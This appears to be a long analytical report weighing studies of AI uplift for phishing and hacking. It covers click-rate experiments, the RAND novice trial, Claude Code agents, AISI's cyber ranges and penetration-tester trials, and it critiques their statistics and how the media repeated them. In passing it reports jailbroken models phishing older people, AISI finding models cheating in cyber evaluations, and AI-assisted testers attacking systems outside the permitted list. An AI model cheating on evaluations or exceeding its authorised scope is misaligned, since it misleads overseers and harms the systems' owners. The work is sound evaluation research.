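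The interval also doesn't account for variation between emails. Everyone in the human expert group received the same email, so the 54 percent click rate applies to that email and not to expert-written emails in general. Another email by the same people might have had a click rate of 30 or 70 percent.

Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, and Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true click rates could be higher because some people never checked their email. But they counted anyone who clicked as active, so dividing by the 60 would remove only people who didn't click and would exaggerate the rate. A journal article, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same 101 people and click rates, so it isn't a replication.

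### The choice of control group

The AI emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as the control email and about as many as the expert's. The right comparison for measuring uplift depends on what the attacker would have done without AI.

The control email is a reasonable baseline for a criminal who would otherwise send ordinary spam, but the AI emails also made different offers, such as a research collaboration in the recipient's field. The control email mentioned a research seminar, and the researchers had repeatedly toned it down because email providers kept blocking it. The experts got 54 percent with a single general invitation to join a research project, so much of the gap between the control and AI emails probably came from making students an attractive offer, which doesn't require AI.

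In the experiment, AI-written emails got no more clicks than emails carefully written by hand, but they took much less work. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to research a person and write a tailored email, while the AI did both for roughly four cents. For 1,000 targets, that is about 570 hours of work by hand or $40 with AI. This kind of help would show up as more phishing attempts rather than a higher success rate.

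Comparing AI-written emails with weak human-written ones can also make AI look better than it is in studies that don't measure clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's archive. Emails usually get into such an archive because somebody recognised them as phishing, so the most convincing human-written ones are likely to be missing.

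Comparisons between years have a similar problem. In an earlier experiment by Heiding's group with 112 participants, GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44 percent and human-crafted ones up to 79 percent. The later tie at 54 percent came more from the human rate falling by 25 points than from the AI rate rising by 10.

### Larger and newer experiments

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of a German university. The emails were written by either a human or AI, and were either generic or personalised, in all four combinations. Small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware searched for each email address, profiled the person and wrote the email. For 100 randomly chosen people, a senior security researcher did the same job with the same information,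 taking seven minutes per person.

| Message | Sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 24.2% |

The 10.0 percent is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other rates, it would be 10.4 percent.

AI made no clear difference to the click rate for generic emails. In two training exercises in 2024, staff at the same university had clicked on human-written emails 5.3 and 7.0 percent of the time, so the choice of template and staff mattered more than whether AI wrote the email.

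Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That overstates the effect, because they could personalise emails only for staff who had information about them online, and most of the generic emails went to staff who had none. They also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information, whose click rate was about 6 percent when averaged across subgroups. Among comparable people, personalisation raised the click rate from about 6 to 10 percent, which is less than double.

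The human did much better than the AI, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the human's 24 percent runs from about 17 to 34 percent. The 2024 experiment found a tie, perhaps because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the emails there, was stronger than the small models used at the German university. None of the click experiments described here used a model released in 2026, so current models may well do better than these figures suggest.

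Even with weaker emails, the AI would get more clicks than the human. The human needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. In the same time, the AI could write about 930 emails on a single graphics processor. At its lower click rate of about 10%, those would get about 93 clicks, almost four times as many.

The absolute rates are hard to apply to real attacks. The university warned staff a week in advance about phishing training, which probably lowered all four rates, and let the emails bypass the spam filter, which probably raised them. Results also differ widely between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients in three organisations, where click rates on AI-written emails exceeded 30 percent in some cases, particularly at smaller companies. They also cite a university study by Bethany and colleagues in which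 AI matched human writers at phishing that appears to come from a colleague's account.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11 percent) clicked on one. The click rate per email was 4.5 percent. They sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the experiment can't measure uplift. The results also don't show that older people are much harder to fool than the students who clicked 54 percent of the time, because one of the emails to the seniors offered a free coffee and was personalised only with a name.

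Heiding and Lermen also report results by model. The 91 emails from Meta's models got 8 clicks, while the 40 from DeepSeek's got none. But if DeepSeek's true click rate were 5 percent, 40 emails would still get no clicks about one time in eight.

The newest study, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge emails that they knew were simulated phishing. GPT-4o wrote the emails at four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a real coworker and a shared project. The odds that a participant would say they'd click rose by 28 percent with each level. If 20 percent of people intended to click at the lowest level (a hypothetical figure), about 34 percent would at the highest. Accurate details made the emails more convincing, but wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. The study is evidence of what makes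 AI-written emails convincing, but weak evidence of how many people would click in a busy inbox, and it again had no human-written emails for comparison.

### How 54 percent became a fact about real attacks

In its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft (2025) writes that people clicked on 54 percent of phishing emails automated with AI, against 12 percent for "standard attempts". These figures come from the experiment with 101 university recruits, but the passage doesn't mention an experiment. Readers would naturally take them as observations of real attacks, because Microsoft sees an enormous amount of real phishing. A footnote two sentences later cites the 2024 paper, but it is attached to a claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, and it describes only that claim.

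"Standard attempts" is also an overstatement, because the term refers to one spam email that about 25 people received. The comparison omits the human experts' 54 percent, which would have changed its meaning.

Microsoft later used the 54 percent as a headline number in a summary sheet, under the word "Speed", although a click rate doesn't measure speed. It appears next to a count of 15.9 billion real attempts to create accounts, taken from Microsoft's own monitoring. Readers have no way to tell that the 54 percent is based on about 14 clicks.

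News outlets repeated the claim as Microsoft's finding. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* attributes it to the Microsoft report through another news site. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* goes further by comparing AI phishing with "human ones" in its full headline, although the best human-written email in the experiment did just as well as the AI.

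By April 2026, Microsoft was presenting the figure as an observation. Its *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) says that when attackers build AI into phishing, "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%", compared with roughly 12 percent for traditional campaigns. The post's only footnote leads to Microsoft's own 2025 report. The post also calls the difference a 450 percent increase, but going from 12 to 54 percent is an increase of 350 percent, as Heiding and colleagues state.

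Microsoft could have its own data showing the same two percentages, but it has not published any, and the match would be a remarkable coincidence. The April post is therefore not independent evidence that real AI phishing works better. Counting the paper, the journal article, the annual report and the blog post as four sources would mean counting the same 101 people four times.

### From a click to a stolen account

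Heiding and Lermen describe the older volunteers who clicked as "compromised", but clicking only took them to a page explaining the study. None of the three click experiments described in detail here measured whether people would go on to type in a password. Someone curious about a research job might open a link and still refuse to log in. For an attacker who wants passwords, several more steps have to work:

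accounts taken = emails sent × share delivered × share clicked × share who enter a password × share of those logins that work

Phishing can become less successful even when the click rate more than doubles. In an invented example, an attacker sends 10,000 emails, 90 percent arrive, and 4 percent of those get a click. If a quarter of the people who click enter a password and 10 percent of the stolen logins work, the attacker gets 9 accounts. Raising the click rate to 10 percent brings that to about 22. If better login protection then meant that only 1 percent of the stolen logins worked, the attacker would get about 2.

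The emails in the live test did not go through the German university's spam filter. When Czybik and colleagues tested the filter on their attacks, it flagged only 1 of 3,949. By contrast, the control email in the 2024 experiment reached inboxes only after the researchers had edited it. AI may help attackers by getting more emails delivered, and an experiment that bypasses the filter would miss this effect. Filters can start to block these emails once attackers reuse the same sender names or web addresses.

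Multifactor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft estimates that it reduces the risk of a compromised account by more than 99 percent, but criminals can get around many versions of it. Tycoon2FA, a phishing service rented out by subscription, sat between the victim and the real login page and stole the session after the victim logged in. Microsoft linked the service to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. This method works the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the phishing email.

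When one employee reports a phishing email, the security team may be able to delete every other copy. Francia and colleagues found that as emails became more personal, participants who didn't intend to click were less likely to choose to report them and more likely to choose to delete them. If people behave this way at work, attackers who personalise their emails could have more time to find a victim, an advantage that click rates don't measure. But participants had to pick one of four answers in a survey, and real employees often ignore an email.

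A scammer may not want more clicks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. A convincing email would draw replies from many people who waste the scammer's time and never pay. The argument applies mainly to frauds that need a long conversation, and it is weaker if AI can hold that conversation cheaply.

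Czybik and colleagues reply, in effect, that one compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation. That gives defenders good reason to worry about phishing, but it can make a higher click rate matter less. If 40 of 1,000 employees click a phishing email and each click has a 10 percent chance of letting the attacker in, the attacker has a 98.5 percent chance of success. Raising the number of clicks to 100 adds almost nothing. If each click has a 1 percent chance, the same increase raises the attacker's chance of success from 33 to 63 percent.

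### Whether real phishing succeeds more often

The strongest field evidence of a change comes from Microsoft's incident responders. Attackers got in through phishing in 23 percent of the intrusions they investigated between July 2025 and June 2026, up from 7 percent a year earlier (Markovic, 2026, *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*). In Verizon's breach data, phishing's share stayed at 16 percent, but that data ends in October 2025 and would not show any later rise.

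The increase is too large to come only from investigators identifying the cause more often. In the previous year, they found no cause in about 20 percent of cases, and leaving those out would raise phishing's share only from 7 percent to about 9 percent. Something probably changed in the cases Microsoft investigated, but phishing's share of intrusions doesn't measure how often phishing succeeds, and the customers who asked for help may have differed from those of the previous year.

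Microsoft's figures also depend heavily on which data it uses. For that earlier year, its 2025 report attributed 6 percent of intrusions to phishing and 11 percent to attacks on public-facing software, while its 2026 report gives 7 and 15 percent. The method or the set of cases must have changed between the two editions. In a separate set of customer alerts in the 2025 report, phishing accounted for 35 percent of attacks.

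The number of phishing emails is no better a measure of success, because it depends on the services that criminals rent. In March 2026, Microsoft and its partners seized 330 web domains belonging to Tycoon2FA, a service that at its peak accounted for about 62 percent of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked each month. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that phishing linked to the service then fell by 92 percent from its earlier average. A change that large could hide a considerable effect of AI in either direction.

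Microsoft (2026) makes a more modest claim on its page for the 2026 report than it did in April, writing that phishing and similar techniques "remain effective" as AI changes their speed, scale and personalisation. None of these publications gives a success rate for real phishing over time, with or without AI, and victim surveys such as Proofpoint's can't supply one. Large email providers are best placed to calculate it because they can often see both the phishing emails that reach an inbox and the suspicious logins that follow.

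## A randomised trial of novice hackers, and the same tasks given to AI agents

Much of the technical work in an attack comes after a stolen password has let the attacker in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial from RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled people with that work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried practice hacking challenges, half with AI and half without. The group without AI provides a comparison that breach data, victim surveys and banned accounts lack.

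### The trial and its results

The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three complete attack chains, and participants had eight hours. Aguirre and colleagues sorted participants into skill tiers. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, but the trial was about people less skilled than expert hackers, whom other researchers have studied separately.

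The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so a model could explain a step or write a script, but the person had to run it and work out what to do when it failed.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share finishing the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
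| Speed with AI, among those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

The estimates of uplift for finishing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed, so Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for uplift as limited. However, the trial was too small to show that AI didn't help.

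### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

By convention, a result is significant if a gap between the two groups at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5 percent of the time if AI made no difference. A trial's statistical power is its chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, and the number of people they need to reach it depends on the success rates in the two groups.

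Assume that 30 percent of novices can finish the easiest chain unaided and that AI raises this by 18 points to 48 percent. The standard approximation is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.0324 ≈ 110

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The trial would need about 220 novices in total, but it had 157 participants, only some of whom were novices.

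If half of the participants were novices, there would have been about 39 novices in each group. A trial that size would detect a real 18-point gain only about 38 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval around an observed gain of 18 points would run from about −3 to +39. That range covers everything from AI making novices slightly worse to an alarming rise from 30 percent to 69 percent. A trial this imprecise doesn't show that AI is harmless.

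Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 39 people per group, the observed gap would have to reach about 21 points to be statistically significant, so if the true gain were 18 points, every significant result would overestimate it.

This calculation depends heavily on the 30 percent baseline. If only 5 percent of novices could finish unaided, 54 people per group would be enough to detect an 18-point gain. That gain would also multiply the success rate by 4.6 (from 5 to 23 percent), compared with 1.6 for the same gain from a 30 percent baseline (from 30 to 48 percent).

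The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. With 39 people in each of the four groups and the same 30 percent baseline, the 13-point difference between their gains has a margin of error of about 30 points. Detecting a 5-point gain from that baseline would take almost 1,400 people per group. Technical participants may also have gained less because more of them could already finish the easiest chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may narrow the gap between skill levels, as other studies have found. That is plausible, and the completion and speed results both point in that direction, but this trial adds little evidence for it.

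### Counting only those who finished

The speed figures, like CrowdStrike's average breakout time, cover only those who succeeded. Aguirre and colleagues randomly assigned all participants, but AI can affect who finishes, so the finishers in the two groups may not be comparable.

For example, three of ten novices might finish without AI, in two, three and four hours, an average of three hours. With AI, the same three people take half as long, and two others who would have failed finish in six and seven hours. The average among finishers is now 3.5 hours, so AI appears to have slowed novices down, although it helped all five. The real figure of 2.2 could be too low for this reason. It could also be too high, if slow people with AI gave up sooner. The share of all participants who finish within two hours avoids the problem. In the example, it rises from 10 to 30 percent.

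Results on later questions in a chain have the same problem. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions, and call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation that got them started, rather than helping equally with every task. But if AI gets weaker novices past the first question, the AI group will contain more weak novices at the second, and AI will look less useful there than it is.

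If the onboarding explanation is right, AI could increase the number of people who attempt attacks as well as their success rate, because beginners who would have quit after an hour would keep going. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. The trial can't show how many more people would attempt attacks, because its participants had agreed to spend the time and weren't risking arrest.

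### The floor effect on the harder chains

The harder chains were so difficult that almost everyone failed them, which left the trial little chance of detecting any help from AI (a floor effect). Recruiting more participants would have been an expensive way to fix this.

In a hypothetical chain of five steps, an unaided novice has a 20 percent chance of completing each step, and AI doubles that to 40 percent. The chance of finishing the whole chain rises from 0.03 percent to 1 percent, a 32-fold increase. But with 78 people in each group, there is still a 45 percent chance that nobody in the AI group finishes. In that case, almost certainly nobody in the unaided group would finish either, and the result could be reported as AI making no difference.

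Scoring each step separately would help. With 78 or 79 people per group, as RAND had across all skill levels, a trial has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the first step's success rate from 20 to 40 percent. Giving participants more time could also help, since a criminal who fails in eight hours can try again the next day.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating future measurements on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. They also want a shared database linking AI misuse to real attacks. The first recommendation would do more to improve a trial, because a novice who gets better at four steps of an attack still can't complete it if they remain stuck on the fifth. A model that helps with only that fifth step could be enough for them to complete the attack.

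### What the refusals did

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them at some point. Of those, 40 percent, or about 16 of the roughly 78 people with AI, needed three or more follow-ups.

Half of the participants could have met a refusal even if the models refused only a small share of requests. For example, if a model refuses 3 percent of requests and each person makes 25, about 53 percent of people will meet at least one refusal. The high compliance rates that Lukošiūtė and Swanda measured on older models are therefore compatible with what RAND's participants experienced.

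Refusals probably reduced the uplift somewhat, since they slowed people down. They can't be the main reason people failed on the harder chains, because half of the people with AI met no refusals and nearly all of that half failed too. Still, the trial measured help from models with their safeguards on, and an attacker who knows how to get around those safeguards might have got more.

### The same challenges, given to Claude Code

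Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a second study of the same challenges with a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for a total of less than $20.

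The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. They stepped in only a little, to deal with frozen processes.

The novices' failure on the harder chains therefore shows what unskilled people could not do in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot, not the limit of what AI could help them do. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks, and that it is reasonable to assume unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

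No novices took part in the second study, though. RAND's researchers ran the agent, and they knew that every challenge had a solution. They could presumably tell a frozen process from a slow one more easily than a beginner could. The researchers had to do so little that many beginners would probably succeed too, but the study didn't test this.

An afternoon trial with 20 volunteers could settle whether novices can repeat what RAND's researchers did, because a very large effect can be detected with very few people. If nine of ten novices with an agent finished a hard chain and none of ten without AI did, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 8,000 trials. The earlier trial needed hundreds of people because it was designed to detect a modest improvement.

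It is also unclear how much of the change came from better models, because RAND switched both from 2025 models to 2026 ones and from chatbots to an agent. The software around a model can make a large difference. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18 models in tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, but rivalled the top model when connected to hacking tools through software that kept it on task. Perhaps some of the models in RAND's trial could have solved the harder chains in 2025 if participants had been able to use them as agents.

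In mid-September 2025, the month RAND's trial began, Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 group running Claude Code, an AI agent, against real organisations. The trial was a reasonable test of what chatbots did for beginners, but the best-equipped attackers had switched to agents before most of its participants finished.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved it time and money. They take this as a warning that half-repaired systems could be cheap to attack again. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because the second model's time and cost no longer show what the attack would take from scratch. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read the logs as well as count the solved tasks.

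### Targets that don't fight back

The challenges had no defenders to watch for intruders or remove the agent, even if its activity was obvious. Real companies vary a lot in how well they detect and remove intruders, and this can matter more than the attacker's skill.

If an attacker can complete all 32 steps of an attack when left alone, but each step has a 1 percent chance of setting off an alert that gets the attacker thrown out, the attack succeeds 72 percent of the time. At 5 percent per step, it succeeds 19 percent of the time. A test without defenders would give a success rate of 100 percent in both cases.

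Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and point out that defenders may also be using AI. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. For example, an agent that beats a tired security team at a small hospital might fail against a bank's team.

The passive test is still fairly realistic for many small businesses, because they have nobody watching their networks. Some also leave known flaws unpatched for months. RAND's second study is more worrying for these businesses than for a company with a security team on duty all night.

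### AISI's simulated networks

AISI also tests models without human partners, on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved RAND's challenges, completed an average of 16 steps.

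Models then improved quickly, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes. A newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had previously solved. In July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished The Last Ones once in a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart. NIST, the US standards agency, published the results.

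| Published in 2026 | Network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
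| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, some of these differences could be luck. Two equally good models would fairly often score as far apart as 3 and 6 successes out of 10. The change from no model finishing to several finishing repeatedly is much less likely to be luck.

Kimi K3's single success may matter more to attackers than other models' higher scores. The model reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6 did in April. If that performance carries over to RAND's challenges, which nobody has shown, a model that can solve them is now free to download, and attackers can try to remove the refusals that slowed RAND's participants. AISI found in mid-2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months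 earlier.

### Zero Energy

The last three rows of the table come from Zero Energy, a harder network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a route for the attacker in The Last Ones, but planted none in Zero Energy. It built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run.

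In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. News coverage mostly quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's researchers were struck that the models got in by testing hypotheses about the network and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

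Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, which is still high. However, all twelve attempts were on the same network. They show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy, but they are much weaker evidence of what share of real companies it could break into.

Several features of the test made the attack easier:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not behave the same way.
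- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to alerts.
- AISI turned off one set of Windows security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended.

AISI treats the models as having started with a foothold, but they had no login details. This mistake matters most for claims about breaking in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test the two starting points separately.

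Other features made the test harder than a real attack could be. AISI kept the models off the internet, while real attackers could spend more money or have a skilled person guide the models. Zero Energy also had no real users to trick, although deceiving staff is one of the most common ways into a company.

The security company Irregular got a less dramatic result with GPT-6 Astra in September. The model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. The results may differ because Irregular's targets were harder than Zero Energy, because its tests gave the model less time, or because of AISI's setup mistake. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 52 percent on evasion, against 51 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it did better at finding and exploiting flaws (100 percent against 85).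 If evasion is improving that slowly, results from networks without defenders will increasingly overstate what the models can do against companies that have defenders.

A security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. AISI has not published a test of whether a security team would notice such a run.

AISI also didn't measure uplift, as RAND's trial did. It didn't test how much the models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy, and no group of people tried the same network without AI. That comparison is hardly needed for beginners, who would almost certainly fail alone. For a professional team that could have broken in anyway, the models might save a few weeks of wages.

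### Results that expire before publication

RAND ran its trial from September 2025 to January 2026 and published the results on 28 May. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). From start to publication, the automated test took three weeks and the human trial took about nine months.

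AISI measures models' cyber ability by the length of task they complete 80 percent of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs for it, which AISI either records or estimates. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, it would nearly quadruple over the nine months of RAND's trial and write-up.

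The real change was probably larger. On a tight computing budget, AISI's figure was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the month the trial began. RAND's participants mostly failed tasks that were too hard for them, but less than a year later, in May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt. AISI can no longer estimate the longest task the newest models can handle, because its tasks aren't long enough.

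AISI cautions that this trend relies on estimates of experts' completion times for most of the tasks, and that success on the tasks doesn't show how models would do against defended, real-world systems. But even if the true doubling time were twice as long, a nine-month delay would make a trial's models outdated.

Some of this delay is hard to avoid, because researchers have to recruit participants, give each a day's work, analyse the results and get the report through review. Using fewer participants would save time, but it would further reduce the trial's statistical power, which was already too low.

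Only the AI group's results go out of date quickly, though. A novice without AI in December 2026 is probably about as good at hacking as one in September 2025, as long as the researchers keep AI-written answers out of the search results. RAND could therefore reuse its control group's results and recruit new people only for the AI group each time a major model comes out.

That loses some of the benefit of random assignment, since the new recruits may be more skilled than the old ones. This could easily produce a false result when the gain is 5 or 18 points, but it hardly matters when the jump is from almost nobody to almost everybody.

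The tasks would have to change as well. If every participant with an agent finishes every chain in an hour, the trial can no longer show whether one model helps more than another or whether skill still makes a difference. New tasks need a new control group, so the researchers would have to repeat the slow and expensive version at least occasionally. Adding defenders would make each round even slower, but would give a better idea of what happens when a novice with an agent attacks a company that is actively defending itself.

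## Experienced hackers working with AI

Experienced criminals are already attacking, so any help they get from AI could lead to successful attacks much sooner than help given to beginners, who would still have to decide to attack someone. RAND's trial provides little evidence about experienced criminals because its participants were less skilled than expert hackers. Better evidence comes from penetration testers, who are authorised to break into organisations' systems to find weaknesses before criminals do.

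### A trial with penetration testers

Researchers in China recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience for *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and matched them into 20 pairs with similar backgrounds. They randomly chose one person in each pair to work with AI. In a small trial, matching keeps either group from getting most of the experts by luck. In each group, 13 of the 20 people had at least a sustained record of independent testing.

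Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network, starting with one network address and a list of permitted targets. The AI group used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model the researchers chose partly because it seldom refuses requests during authorised testing. Security experts checked each reported weakness against the evidence and gave it 1 to 8 points for severity.

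| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Of those, high or critical severity | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| People who got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

The internal network matters most for real attacks. All 40 people got a foothold in the public-facing part of the network, but only 15 percent of those without AI got further, compared with 65 percent of those with AI, a ratio of 4.3. Because the groups were small, the 95 percent intervals are wide, running from about 20 to 70 percentage points for the gain and from about 1.5 to 13 for the ratio. The person with AI also outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,500 trials. AI almost certainly helped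 on this network, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

Testers who broke in reached about eight systems on average, with or without AI. AI may still have helped after the break-in, because the three who got in without it were probably among the strongest testers, while the 13 who got in with it must have included some who would otherwise have failed to get in.

The gap may overstate how much AI helps someone used to working without it. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 95 percent had used AI for such testing in the past year. If the trial's participants were similar, the group without AI had to give up a tool they normally relied on.

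The study also used only one network. Of the 13 people with AI who got inside, 12 used the same weak web application, so their successes are closer to one discovery repeated 12 times than to 12 separate tests. Two of the people without AI got in through a gateway that nobody with AI managed to exploit. On a network with the gateway but not the weak application, the result could have been very different.

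AI also made people more likely to break the rules. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI tested systems that weren't on the permitted list, compared with two of the 20 without. This is a serious problem for a professional, but criminals aren't bound by such a list. The extra activity might get a criminal noticed, but the trial didn't measure detection.

### The same AI without a human

Yu and colleagues also let the AI attack the network by itself. It made 22 findings and scored 76, more than the average person in either group, but never got into the internal network. The researchers conclude that people and AI working together get deeper into a network than either does alone.

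But they ran the AI alone only once. Even if it had the same 65 percent chance of getting inside as the people using it, a single run would fail 35 percent of the time. Five failures in a row would have been much better evidence, since at that success rate they would happen only about 0.5 percent of the time.

The recordings give the conclusion some support. The AI working alone spent its time on one application without success. When one participant's AI got stuck on the same application, the participant directed it to a different one, and it got in. Another participant's AI reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually succeeded. A third participant accepted a similar report from their AI and stopped.

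People who stepped in more often also scored higher. This is weaker evidence, because someone who gets further into a network has more decisions to make.

Other agents have needed less help. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, an agent called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professionals on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The benefit of a human partner may therefore depend on the model and the software around it, and could shrink as both improve.

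### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box, a company that runs a hacking practice platform, published a much larger comparison. In November 2025, it held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag competition. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human-only teams |
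|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

AI seems to help weak teams most when measured by solve rate, but strong teams most when measured by speed, so news coverage could report either result. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 percent slower than comparable human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says that AI teams were slightly slower on average, while Hack The Box reports that their median was 43 percent faster. Both can be true if a few very slow solves raised the AI teams' average. Like RAND's, these speed figures count only those who finished, so they could make AI look less helpful to weak teams than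 it was.

### Why NeuroGrid isn't a controlled comparison

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid "the largest controlled comparison" of its kind, and Help Net Security repeated the word "controlled". Hack The Box's press release uses the more accurate term "side-by-side". Teams chose whether to use AI, and the AI and human-only teams entered separate competitions.

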